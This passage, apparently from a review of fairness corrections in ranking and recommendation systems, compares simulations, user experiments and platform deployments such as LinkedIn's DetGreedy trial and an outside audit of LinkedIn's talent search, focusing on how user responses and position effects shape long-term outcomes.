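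As the retrained recommender came to favour women, the rule had to move fewer artists, so r in the linear model was negative. But the simulated users could only respond this way, because they played whatever the site showed them and so every woman who entered a top ten gained a play. They also ignored order within the top ten, so the simulation left out the position effect that makes reordering worthwhile on a real page.

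In *Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2023), Bauer and Ferraro tested other corrections over 20 simulated rounds, with the same listeners, who followed the recommendations. One correction moved the highest-ranked woman to first place, and another alternated women and men. A third trained two recommenders, each on all the women and half of the men, and averaged their scores. All three placed women higher than plain ALS did. After that, the highest-ranked woman's position and women's share of the list stayed level, and Bauer and Ferraro concluded that no strategy had broken the feedback loop.

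Some of those lines would be level however listeners responded to the new artists, because a rule that alternates women and men always produces lists with 50% women. The rule could also hide a change in the underlying recommender, since users would still see the same balance.

### How much user choice matters

*It's Not You, It's Me* (2024) tested the choice model directly by simulating four types of user over five rounds, using data from about 78,000 Last.fm users. The first type plays all ten artists, and the second plays each with probability 0.5. The third reads from the top, plays each artist with probability 0.5, and stops after each one with probability 0.3. The fourth does the same but is 10% more likely to play male artists.

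The researchers combined these users with two recommenders and several reordering rules, and found that the rule affected fairness far more than the choice model did. Moving men down seven places improved women's exposure the most. FA\*IR, with a target of 50%, improved it the least, even less than moving a single woman to the top. This is plausible because, under logarithmic weights, first place alone receives 22% of the exposure in a list of ten, whereas FA\*IR with a 10% threshold accepts a top ten with only three women.

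The results also depended on the recommender. Results with ALS hardly changed between rounds, while results with BPR, which learns by comparing artists a user has played to those they haven't, varied without a clear trend. The researchers could not tell whether the new plays or randomness in training caused this variation, because separating the two would have required many repeated runs.

They conclude, as their title suggests, that fairness over time depends more on the recommender ("me") than on the users ("you"). Fabbri and colleagues had found something similar for recommendations of people to follow. However, users in the music simulation had very little opportunity to affect the outcome. A user with a 0.3 probability of giving up after each artist would look at an average of 3.2 artists per round and play 1.6 of them, or about eight over five rounds. If the bias raises the chance of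 playing a male artist from 0.50 to 0.55, it adds less than one play per user over the whole simulation. That would hardly change the recommendations, since the recommender also learns from each user's earlier listening.

The size of the bias also matters. Suppose women have 25% of past plays, the recommender gives them the same share of the list, and a correction raises that share to 30%. The table shows what the next model would learn from.

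| How much likelier users are to play a man they see | Women's share of new plays | Women's share before the next correction |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 30% | Rises |
| 10% | 28% | Rises |
| 29% | 25% | Stays the same |
| Twice as likely | 18% | Falls |

A long listening history would slow these changes but not reverse them. A bias of 10% is too weak to cancel even this small correction, so the 2024 simulation could not have shown what happens when users strongly favor men. It takes more bias to cancel a larger correction. If women had 40% of the list, users would have to be twice as likely to play men before the gain disappeared.

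The researchers stopped after five rounds because effects had settled by then in earlier work. There, though, users played all ten artists, so five rounds added 50 plays instead of eight. The researchers plan to test more heavily biased users. For now, their result shows that, over a short period, the choice of rule matters more than mild differences in user behaviour.

### Equal exposure in a growing network

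One more music play hardly changes a long listening history, but each accepted recommendation in a social network adds a lasting connection that affects later recommendations. Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, simulated a network of 1,000 members, 65% of them in a majority group, over 2,500 time steps.

A member who opens the page sees 20 suggestions. The chance of connecting with each suggested member rises with the size of the viewer's network, the number of connections the two share, and how similar they are. Members with larger networks also open the page more often. At the starting network sizes, majority members wait about 595 steps between lists and minority members about 657. Over the simulation's 2,500 steps, each member therefore sees only about four lists, or somewhat more as networks grow.

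Majority members started with 30% more connections on average. Without correction, their lead grew to 60%, and they received 75.5% of the exposure. Akpinar and colleagues then required both groups to have equal exposure per member in each list, using the same kind of linear program as Singh and Joachims. With this correction, the majority received 66.3% of the exposure, close to its 65% share of members. An exposure audit would have found almost nothing wrong, but the gap in network size kept growing, though more slowly. Minority members ended with about two more connections each than they would have had without the correction.

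One cause is that majority members tend to share more connections with the viewer, so the viewer is more likely to connect with them after seeing them in a list. As a result, groups that are seen equally often do not gain equal numbers of connections.

The other cause is the viewers' behavior. Majority members open the page more often and make more connections per visit. Each connection enlarges the viewer's network as well as that of the person listed, but a rule about who appears in lists doesn't address who views them.

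A second correction separated the two causes by requiring each list to give both groups the same expected number of new connections per member, which compensates for lower acceptance. The majority then received 65.4% of the connections that people gained by appearing in lists, almost exactly its population share. But its share was 68.7% when Akpinar and colleagues counted both ends of every connection. The gap still grew, though more slowly than under equal exposure.

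### The urn theorem

Akpinar and colleagues analysed a simpler version mathematically, as an urn model. In the classic example, someone draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour, so each draw changes the odds of the next. In their model, the balls represent the ends of connections.

One new member joins at each step, and belongs to the minority with probability r. (In this model only, r is the minority's share of members, not the user response.) The site suggests existing members one at a time until the newcomer accepts one, which gives the newcomer exactly one connection. Majority newcomers accept someone from their own group with probability p₀ and someone from the other group with probability 1 − p₀. For minority newcomers, these probabilities are p₁ and 1 − p₁.

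Without correction, the site suggests people in proportion to how many connections they already have. Under equal exposure, each suggestion is a minority member with probability r. By the theorem, the minority's expected share of all connection ends then converges to a fixed value, which can be calculated from a formula and does not depend on the initial network.

The formula is easiest to follow with numbers. Let r = 0.35 and p₀ = p₁ = 0.7.

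- A suggestion to a majority newcomer leads to a connection with the majority with probability 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, and with the minority with probability 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105. The newcomer therefore ends up with a minority member 0.105/0.56 = 18.75% of the time.
- For a minority newcomer, the corresponding probabilities are 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195 and 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245. The newcomer ends up with a minority member 0.245/0.44 = 55.7% of the time.

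Of all newcomers, 31.7% connect to a minority member (0.65 × 18.75% + 0.35 × 55.7%). The other end of each connection is a newcomer, and 35% of newcomers belong to the minority. The minority's share of all connection ends is therefore the average of 31.7% and 35%, or 33.3%.

The minority would need a 35% share for the two groups to have equal average networks, so majority members keep a lead of about 8%. If the site instead suggests people in proportion to their connections, the same reasoning gives the minority a share of 32.2% and the majority a lead of about 13%. Equal exposure removes only about two-fifths of the minority's shortfall. Both groups prefer their own members equally strongly, but this preference favours the majority because most of the people looking at suggestions belong to it.

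In the model, a temporary correction cannot have a permanent effect, because the limit without correction does not depend on the starting network either. But the effect can last a long time, because old connections remain. After the correction ends in this example, about a third of the gain disappears by the time the number of connections has doubled, and about three-quarters by the time it has grown tenfold. An operator who checked soon after switching off the correction could easily mistake the remaining gain for a permanent one.

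Akpinar and colleagues also construct a correction that does reach 35%. The site discards some suggestions before showing them, and recalculates the probabilities of doing so at each step from the minority's current share of connections. It chooses them so that every newcomer has a 35% chance of connecting to a minority member. (The published formula for majority newcomers contains a sign error, but the formula for minority newcomers is correct and the other should mirror it.)

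This correction has to continue indefinitely, even after the minority has reached its 35%. The site must keep only 30% of candidates from the newcomer's own group and 70% of the rest, which exactly offsets the preference for one's own group. The site also has to know those preferences, and the theorem treats them as constant. Akpinar and colleagues warn that where users discriminate directly against a group, showing them more of its members could harm the group.

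### Fair rounds that add up to an unfair total

A rule can also fail over time because it has no record of earlier rounds. *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation* (Mansoury and Mobasher, 2023) illustrates this with lists of four items from two groups. Each group gets two places in every round, so the groups are treated equally. But the same two items from each group take most of those places, so after five rounds these four items have received most of the exposure.

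*It's Not You, It's Me* reports a similar pattern in music, where women received less exposure than men and that exposure went to a smaller fraction of them. A platform could close the gap between men and women by repeatedly promoting a few famous women, and a group audit would miss that women's exposure was concentrated among a few.

Mansoury and Mobasher tested a method that gives each item the same target number of places in every round. The method cannot meet the target exactly because it is also designed to keep the lists accurate. The recommender keeps ranking the same items highly, so the shortfalls affect the same items each time and accumulate. If they affected different items each time, they would largely cancel out over many rounds.

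Their repair divides each item's target by the exposure it has received so far, so an item with twice as much past exposure gets half the target. This resembles the accumulated shortfall in FairCo, applied to single items instead of groups. As printed, the formula rounds the result down to a whole number. The target would then be zero for every item whose past exposure exceeds one round's fair share, however large the excess. The simulation may have scaled the numbers differently.

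The simulations ran the original and repaired methods for 600 rounds on MovieLens film ratings. The repaired method spread total exposure more evenly and showed more of the films at least once. Both methods gave slightly less accurate lists than the plain recommender.

The simulated viewers were even more compliant than the music listeners in that their chance of clicking depended only on a film's position, falling from 61% in first place to less than 1% in tenth. A film that moved up therefore always gained clicks. The experiment supports keeping a running total of exposure, but it cannot show whether real viewers would accept the films that this method moves to the top.

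### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Main measure | How simulated users respond | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferraro and colleagues | Women's share and first position | Play the whole top ten | Recommender increasingly favours women |
| Bauer and Ferraro | Women's share and first position | Play the whole top ten | Higher level, then flat |
| *It’s Not You, It’s Me* | Women's exposure in lists | Four choice models, with a bias of at most 10% | Level depends on the rule and changes little |
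| Akpinar and colleagues | Gap in average network size | Prefer similar people and shared connections | Gap grows more slowly |
| Mansoury and Mobasher | Total exposure of each item | Click by position only | More even if the rule counts past exposure |

Much of the disagreement disappears when results are compared on the same measure. Reordering directly controls exposure, so exposure tends to settle at the level the rule sets. Network size also depends on who is looking, who accepts and what happened before. In the connection simulation, exposure was close to its target while the gap in network size was growing, so the correction would have looked successful if only exposure had been measured.

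Even without a correction, the result depends on what is measured. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes another simulation of repeated recommendations of people. Four of the five recommenders mostly left the minority's visibility unchanged, although in some cases they reduced it. This is consistent with the growing lead that Akpinar and colleagues found, since visibility can stay level while one group gains more connections from it.

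The assumptions about users are harder to reconcile. Some simulated users accept whatever they are given, and others have fixed preferences. None of the five studies simulates users who react to the correction itself by losing trust in the order, resenting the change or leaving the site. Artists feared these reactions, which could make r large and positive. None of the studies reports switching off the correction partway through, so they cannot show directly whether a fair result would last without it.

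The recommender can also change the result. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) tests this with the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. Each simulated purchase follows a recommendation with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise comes from a separate model of independent choice. The simulation covers two years and retrains the recommender every month.

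One simulation compared customers who always followed recommendations with customers who never did. Always following them made customers' purchases 110% more similar with a recommender called LightGCN, but 33% less similar with another called NeuMF. Both tests used the same data and model of independent choice, so researchers who each tested only one recommender could have drawn opposite conclusions about whether recommendations make people alike. The framework has no fairness correction, though the paper suggests adding one. It also leaves out price and brand loyalty, and the paper does not test how often the platform should retrain.

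The choice of comparison can also reverse a finding. In a 2025 study, higher adoption rates appeared to make each customer's purchases more varied. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, added listening data from Last.fm and tracked each simulation month by month. Customers who followed recommendations more often still ended with more varied purchases than the others, but variety declined over time at every adoption rate.

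The result of the connection study also depends on the baseline. Equal exposure left the minority better off than it would have been without the correction, but further behind than it was at the start, so the correction did not close the gap.

In their 2026 study, Barlacchi and colleagues report the decline for all adoption rates, and the rates they tested include zero, at which customers ignore recommendations. Recommendations therefore cannot be the only cause. Some of the decline must come from the model of independent choice, which draws two-fifths of a customer's options from their most frequent purchases, or from the way purchases build up over time. A fairness simulation needs an uncorrected run as a baseline, but a run in which users ignore the recommender would also help to separate the recommender's effects from those of the choice model.

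Results also differed between data sets. Under one recommender, moving from no adoption to full adoption raised a standard index of inequality in purchases across Amazon products from 0.71 to 0.95, where 1 is the most unequal. The changes were much milder on Last.fm. A correction that settles in a simulation of music listening may behave differently in a shop or on a jobs site.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

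More realistic simulated users would help only if they were realistic in the relevant ways. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) describes simulated users with a memory and a personal profile, and compares 500 of them with 500 people who used the same interface and recommender. The averages for the two groups differed by at most 0.004 on three measures of behaviour, and by up to 0.05 without memory and profiles.

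This is good agreement, but the recommender stayed fixed. An audit cycle depends on how people respond when the ranking changes, and simulated users could match people perfectly under one ranking but respond wrongly to the next. *PsyBer-Agent* cautions that the comparison does not establish how alternative recommenders would rank in a live test.

A simulation can also be realistic without being useful for comparing search systems. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) examined whether simulated searchers who behave like people also put search systems in the right order of quality. The usual test of realism trains a classifier to tell simulated sessions from real ones and counts the simulation as realistic if the classifier fails. Over 48 comparisons, the correlation between passing this test and ranking systems correctly was only 0.09. A simpler check, which compares how far down the list real and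 simulated users click, had a correlation of 0.43 in absolute value, which still explains less than a fifth of the variation.

*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns that small errors in the response model may compound over many rounds of reordering into misleading claims about fairness, and recommends checking simulators against effects measured in live experiments. In the example with women at 30% of the list, a researcher who assumed a bias of 20% when the real figure was 40% would predict that women's share would rise when it would actually fall, and the prediction would become less accurate with more rounds.

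## Experiments with people shown reordered results

Experiments with people can supply some of the numbers that simulations have to assume. The audit cycle depends on three of them: the position effect δ, the immediate effect s of a correction on the gap between groups, and the user response r one round later. Researchers can measure δ by swapping two results and counting clicks, and s by showing different orders to different people. To measure r, they have to keep observing people after showing them a corrected list, and few have done this.

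### What a higher place is worth

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more often. Google might have put the better result first, so the researchers recruited 22 more students and secretly altered some of their results pages. One group saw Google's order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order. Separate judges compared how relevant the results looked.

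In the first two groups, on pages where the judges preferred the top result, students clicked only that result 34 times and only the second result twice. On pages where the judges preferred the second result, students still clicked only the top one 15 times and only the second nine times. Joachims and colleagues conclude that people trust the search engine's order. These counts show that the effect exists, but there were too few students to measure its size precisely.

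When the results were reversed, students looked further down the page, and the average position of a clicked result went from 2.66 to 4.03. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per search instead of 0.80. So attention shifts when an order gets worse, which is one way a correction could alter δ. But a typical fairness correction changes the order much less than a full reversal does.

In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the design of the 2007 study in 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks when shown first, 55% when shown second and 50% when shown last. Students spent 38 seconds on a reversed page, compared with 17 on a normal one, and many found the best result at the bottom. Relevance influenced their clicks much more than position did, whereas the 2007 study had found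 the opposite.

Most of these students were taking courses related to library and information management, so they may have been unusually careful searchers. Their tasks also had right answers, such as the homepage of a particular zoo. A recruiter choosing among several plausible candidates has no such answer to recognise, so would probably rely more on the ranking.

The best estimates come from people's everyday searches. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, asked 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged their results anew for each search. Over five months it recorded 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google. Google's first result got 43% of clicks in its normal place, 24% when it swapped places with the second, and 16% when it swapped with the third. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved down one place. Losses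 were larger on pages with adverts and shopping boxes, where the boxes and a drop of one place together reduced the first result's clicks by 66%.

δ is the gain from moving up, so these losses have to be converted into gains. A result that goes from 24% to 43% gains 79%. *Performative Power* (2022) gives a comparable figure for search adverts, from an observational study by Narayanan and Kalyanam.

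| Setting | Move | Clicks before and after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday Google searches | Second to first | 24% → 43% | 0.79 |
| Everyday Google searches | Third to first | 16% → 43% | 1.7 |
| Students in Germany | Second to first | 55% → 80% | 0.45 |
| Search adverts | Second to first | 2.3% → 2.8% | 0.21 |

Moving up one place at the top of the list therefore raises clicks by anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths, so an auditor can't safely use another site's δ.

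Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also noticed that whichever result they put first got the most clicks. They describe all of these orders as close to performatively stable, meaning that a site that re-sorted its results by raw clicks would keep whichever order it started with, like the auditor who assumed that δ was 0. However, Google's own first result got more clicks at the top than the results that replaced it there, so the clicks still contained some information about quality.

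The experiment can't measure r, because its method assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect the same person's later searches. To make this plausible, the researchers kept the changes small, and early testers gave no sign of noticing them. They mention that a Bing experiment in the European Commission's case against Google ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. People evidently react to larger reorderings, so researchers who want a clean estimate of δ have good reason to avoid them.

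### AI agents that choose from lists

Some users who choose from ranked lists are now AI agents acting for a person. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings and badges on 500 pages for each of eight product types, then asked three AI models to pick something for a typical customer. Their estimates of position effects can be used to calculate how often each model would choose each slot if all eight products were identical. Without position effects, each slot would be chosen 12.5% of the time.

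| Model | Top row | Most favoured slot | Least favoured slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 27% (top row, second) | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37% (top row, first) | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 20% (top row, third) | 6% |

All three models favoured the top row but differed in which columns they favoured, so no single ordering of the slots from best to worst fits them all. Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference. Strong position effects also remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of product data.

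These models date from 2025 and their successors may behave differently, which is a problem for auditors. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. People's habits rarely change that fast. A platform with many AI customers would have to measure δ separately for each model and repeat the measurement after every major update.

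*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports a milder effect in choices between two products. The agent picked the first one in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, which corresponds to a δ of 0.29. When the products differed little in other ways, the figure rose to about 65%, or a δ of 0.86. The paper also notes that if researchers alternate the order and average the results, an agent that always takes the first product will appear to have no preference, because each product is chosen half the time. Similarly, a shop that alternated two groups of sellers could report equal sales even if its AI customers had never compared the products.

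In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and AI agents chose from 48 songs in random order. People were drawn to early positions more strongly than the agents were, and the effect was small for most of the models. Position effects in AI agents therefore depend on the model and the task, much as they depend on the site for people.

None of these tests measures r either. An agent that retains no memory of earlier searches can't react to corrections made in them, so its r would be zero until its developer changed the model.

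### Employers choosing from corrected lists

Fairness corrections are supposed to change who gets hired as well as who gets clicks. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested whether they affect hiring, using lists from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for everyday jobs. They chose three lists of ten workers, each with seven men and three women, in which most of the women were in the bottom half. They recruited 1,079 people online to act as employers.

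Each participant saw three lists, one for each job, and picked four workers in order of preference. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's order, some a random order, and some the order produced by DetGreedy, LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithm, which put the women in second, fourth and sixth place. Three other groups saw the same lists with the workers' genders swapped. All ten workers fitted on one page, so nobody had to scroll. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to women when women were the minority.

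| Job | Choices counted | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | First | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 |
| Moving assistance | All four | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing | First | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 |
| Event staffing | All four | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Shopping | First | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| Shopping | All four | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

DetGreedy raised women's share of first choices by 7 to 17 percentage points, but their share of all four choices by only 3 to 5. It mostly moved women up within the employers' selections and added few women to them. An audit of the same employers would therefore give a much smaller s if it counted all shortlisted workers than if it counted only first choices.

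For all four choices, the random order achieved more than half of DetGreedy's gain in moving assistance and shopping. This makes sense because, under logarithmic weights, women get 30% of the exposure on average in a random order and 31% with DetGreedy. Much of the benefit apparently came from dropping TaskRabbit's order, which had ranked women low.

The effect also depended on who was on the list. The next table shows averages across the three jobs, again with all four choices counted. Its last column is the gain in choices divided by the gain in exposure, a rough estimate of s.

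| Women's records compared with men's | Women's exposure | Women's share of choices | Gain per point of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 20% → 31% | 18% → 24% | 0.6 |
| Far fewer completed jobs | 23% → 31% | 18% → 22% | 0.5 |
| Slightly better | 21% → 31% | 46% → 47% | 0.1 |

On the list where women had slightly better records, they received almost half of the choices even under TaskRabbit's order, although they were only three of the ten workers. Sühr and colleagues suggest that employers were already trying to pick equal numbers of men and women, which left little imbalance to correct. In event staffing, women's share on this list fell from 49% to 47% after the correction, but each percentage is based on only about 60 people, so the change could easily be chance. The larger differences between lists still suggest that an operator who used one value of s for a whole site would be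 wrong about many searches.

The versions with swapped genders show that a correction can leave a gap between men and women with identical records. Under TaskRabbit's order, men in the minority got 26% of the choices for moving assistance, and women in the minority got 23%. For the other two jobs, women in the minority did better than men in the minority. DetGreedy helped whichever gender was in the minority, but for moving assistance men still got 31% of the choices and women 29%.

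On the list where the minority had completed far fewer jobs, DetGreedy raised men's share of choices for moving jobs from 15% to 23%, but women's only from 17% to 18%. Employers seem to have been more willing to overlook a lack of experience when the mover was a man. This analysis was exploratory, and across the whole experiment the researchers found no significant difference in how much DetGreedy helped each gender.

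Participants also explained their decisions in writing. In a sample of 100 longer answers, about one in eight said they had tried to balance men and women, while 35% wanted to judge similar candidates alike regardless of gender. Some had picked from the bottom of the list to "give inexperienced candidates a chance". Others knowingly favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another.

This last habit could produce a positive r. If recruiters keep a mental tally, a correction that leads them to hire more women in one search could lead them to hire fewer in the next. The comments don't establish how common this is. Participants saw their three lists in random order, so comparing the first and last lists might reveal this effect, but the published analysis pools all three.

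The instructions may have made the correction look more effective than it would be on a real site. Participants read that an algorithm had ranked the workers partly by how likely they were to be hired and do the job well, using full résumés that the participants couldn't see. That gave them a reason to defer to the order. Employers who knew that the platform had reordered the list for fairness might defer less.

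Other evidence on deference is mixed. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés alongside a simulated AI with racial preferences. The participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. If employers accepted corrected recommendations as readily, s would be large, but a faulty correction would also do a lot of damage.

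By contrast, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real platform who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's matches. The lists were fairer still when recruiters deliberated more. This was not a randomised experiment, and recruiters may use manual search for different kinds of job. The two results are compatible if people tend to accept a finished recommendation but use their own judgement when they build a list.

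### Image searches and later choices

A corrected list might also change what people believe, and so affect choices they make when they no longer see the list. The closest experiments use image searches and vary the mix of people in the images rather than the order of the results.

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for the word "person" in the local language of 52 countries. The results tended to show a higher proportion of men in countries with more gender inequality. They then copied these proportions in an experiment with 130 Americans, who saw pictures of people in four occupations that few of them would know, such as peruker (a wigmaker). Men made up nine in ten of the people pictured for some occupations, as in the results for Hungary or Turkey, and half for others, as in the results for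 Iceland or Finland.

Before seeing the pictures, participants tended to assume that a peruker was a man. Afterwards, they named a woman as the more typical worker 58% of the time if they had seen balanced pictures and 31% of the time if they had seen mostly male ones. They then chose between a male and a female applicant for a job in that occupation. The published test statistics imply that they chose the woman about 64% of the time after balanced pictures and 39% after mostly male ones.

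The applicants were the same kind of pair in both conditions, and the search results no longer influenced the choice directly, so the experiment is closer to measuring r than s. Participants shifted toward what they had seen, so r would be negative. Two further experiments, with 137 and 128 participants, included occupations where seven in ten people pictured were women. After seeing those results, participants saw women as more typical and chose them more often.

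The effect is probably near the upper end of what a platform could expect. Participants knew almost nothing about these occupations, so most of their evidence came from a single page of pictures. A page of balanced results adds little to the experience of a recruiter who has met many engineers. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study by Kay and colleagues in which image results shifted people's estimates of the share of women in more familiar occupations by about 7%. Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants also made their choices in the same session, and those choices didn't affect their money or colleagues.

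In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) asked 423 Americans to use Google to find images of 22 occupations, written descriptions of them, or unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated how strongly they associated an occupation with men or women. The images were much more gendered than the texts, and people who had searched for images gave more strongly gendered ratings, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who had searched for descriptions gave about the same ratings as those who had looked up unrelated things.

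Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words for men with science and words for women with the liberal arts. When they took it again three days later, only the group that had searched for images still showed a significantly stronger association than the group that had looked up unrelated things. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive, because psychologists dispute the test's reliability and scores varied between their own studies.

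Three days is a long delay for this kind of research. But the participants had seen Google's ordinary, gendered results, so the experiment indicates that a biased page can have a lasting effect, not whether a balanced page would have an equally lasting one. The delayed test also measured how quickly people paired words, and faster pairing does not necessarily mean they would hire differently.

### Measuring the later response

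*Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) followed people through several web searches in a row on debated topics, and manipulated the order of the results. When results that agreed with a participant's opinion came first, 67% of participants clicked on results from both sides, compared with 91% when opposing results came first. The researchers suggest that people who saw opposing views at the top went looking for agreeable ones lower down. Putting opposing results first thus broadened what people read, even if some of them were looking for views they already agreed with.

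By the third search, participants who had seen different pages in the first two also differed in how familiar they found the results they clicked, so the earlier pages still had some effect. But familiarity doesn't measure whether people were more or less willing to choose the results that the reordering had promoted, and therefore gives neither the size nor the sign of r.

Measuring r directly would require two rounds and two groups of employers. In the first round, one group would see a corrected list and the other would see the original order. In the second round, both groups would see new lists in the original order. The difference between the groups' choices in the second round, divided by the strength of the first correction, would estimate r. If the employers who had seen the corrected list still chose more women than the others, at least part of the gain would have lasted one round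 without the correction.

Such an experiment would have to be large. In the TaskRabbit experiment, DetGreedy raised women's share of the four choices by about 4 points on average. Suppose users counteract 40% of that in the next round, so that the groups differ by 1.6 points. If the share of women among one employer's four choices has a standard deviation of 20 points, roughly what picking at random would produce, the researchers would need almost 2,500 employers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than four times as many people as Sühr and colleagues recruited, and all of them would have to return for a second round. A large platform could find that many among its regular users and follow them for months.

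## Fairness corrections on working platforms

LinkedIn and Meta have run fairness corrections on live systems and published some of the results. Spotify has published a related study of how recommendations relate to listeners' own choices. All three companies could observe far more people than any laboratory experiment could. But LinkedIn and Meta mostly measured whether the correction had reached its target, and reported little about what users did next.

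### LinkedIn's trial of DetGreedy

LinkedIn deployed DetGreedy in LinkedIn Recruiter, a product that companies use to find candidates. Geyik and colleagues describe a three-week trial in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half saw lists reordered to meet a gender target, and the rest saw the usual lists, sorted by score. The target for each search was the share of men and women among all candidates who met the recruiter's criteria.

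A list counted as representative if each gender had at least its target share at every depth, rounded down to a whole candidate. The correction raised the proportion of representative lists from 33% to 95%. LinkedIn also measured MinSkew, the logarithm of the ratio of the worse-off gender's share of the list to its target share. Over the first 100 places, average MinSkew rose from −0.259 to −0.011, which means the worse-off gender went from about 77% of its target share to 99%.

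These figures show that the software worked, but they contain no information about recruiters. DetGreedy builds every list to meet those minimums, and Geyik and colleagues prove that it always can when there are two groups. Another part of the system presumably caused the 5% of searches that still failed.

The trial measured recruiters' behavior by counting InMails, the messages they send to candidates. Neither the number sent nor the number accepted changed significantly, and any change was within about 1%. So recruiters didn't abandon the product or stop writing to the people it showed them, at least in the first three weeks. But the published figures don't separate messages to women from messages to men. Recruiters could have written to many more women, or skipped every woman the algorithm had moved up and written to the next man instead, without changing the totals. The trial therefore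 gives no estimate of s, the correction's immediate effect on who gets contacted, or of the later response r.

LinkedIn then extended the correction to all Recruiter users worldwide. That was reasonable given the results, but it left no uncorrected group for comparing recruiters' behaviour over the following years.

### An outside audit of the same search tool

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) audited the search tool inside Recruiter in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. They believe this was the tool's first independent audit. They worked without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge, and report no response from the company.

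The researchers used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of LinkedIn Recruiter that costs $170 a month. It shows at most 1,000 candidates per search and hides the details of anyone more than three steps away in the account holder's network. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected ranked lists of about 26,000 candidates from 78 different searches. Some searches used broad job titles, and others imitated what a recruiter would type for a real vacancy. They repeated many of the searches on five days. Their software never opened a profile, because LinkedIn adjusts later results to a recruiter's clicks.

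The researchers inferred gender from first names, and the results matched their own labels for 95% of 5,700 profiles. Their labels for race matched those of human annotators only 72% of the time, even with just two categories, so the findings on gender are much more reliable.

In nearly every search for a specific vacancy, women made up a smaller share of the first 25 candidates than of the whole list. For the 12 searches with the fewest hidden candidates, Behzad and colleagues measured MinSkew at the end of each of the first four pages (25 candidates per page). At all four points, it was significantly worse than the −0.011 that LinkedIn had reported.

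Rounding explains some of this. If women are 30% of a candidate pool and hold seven of the first 25 places, their skew is −0.07, even though the rule requires only seven. Behzad and colleagues therefore subtracted the best skew any ordering could achieve at each depth. After this adjustment, women were still clearly below their target at the top.

If LinkedIn was still running DetGreedy on accurate gender labels, recruiters' behaviour since 2018 could not have caused this result, because the algorithm guarantees each gender its minimum share of the list, however low the women's scores fall. The shortfall must come from a change in the algorithm or from differences in measurement. LinkedIn calculated its targets from all matching candidates, using its own gender labels, while the auditors had only first names and the candidates they could see. The auditors also don't know whether LinkedIn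 still uses DetGreedy. According to their summary of LinkedIn's 2023 account of its methods, the company was by then also looking for fixes that don't use demographic information.

Behzad and colleagues found that the gap mostly disappeared by about the hundredth place, and infer that LinkedIn probably still applies some correction by gender. This is weak evidence, because any ranking comes to match the candidate pool as it includes more of the candidates. Six of the eight searches they had chosen for their completeness returned fewer than 200 candidates, so the first 100 places in those six included more than half of the candidates.

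Because the searches were repeated, the researchers could also measure churn, which a single audit round would miss. Churn is the proportion of a group's members in the top places on the first day who were no longer there on a later day. In both the top 25 and the top 50 places, it was about 7 percentage points higher for women than for men. A recruiter who repeated a search during the week was therefore more likely to see the same men again than the same women.

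The difference in rank may explain some of the difference in churn. If women rarely hold the highest places, those in the top 25 are nearer the bottom of that list, and a small reshuffle can push them out. The researchers also could not tell whether a candidate disappeared because the algorithm changed the order or because someone hired them.

The audit covered only the lists, so it can't show whether recruiters wrote to the women they saw. The researchers considered testing the algorithm with invented candidates, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks made this difficult. They ask the company to allow test accounts that real recruiters never see. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), the company had said it would explore audits by "vetted external expert groups".

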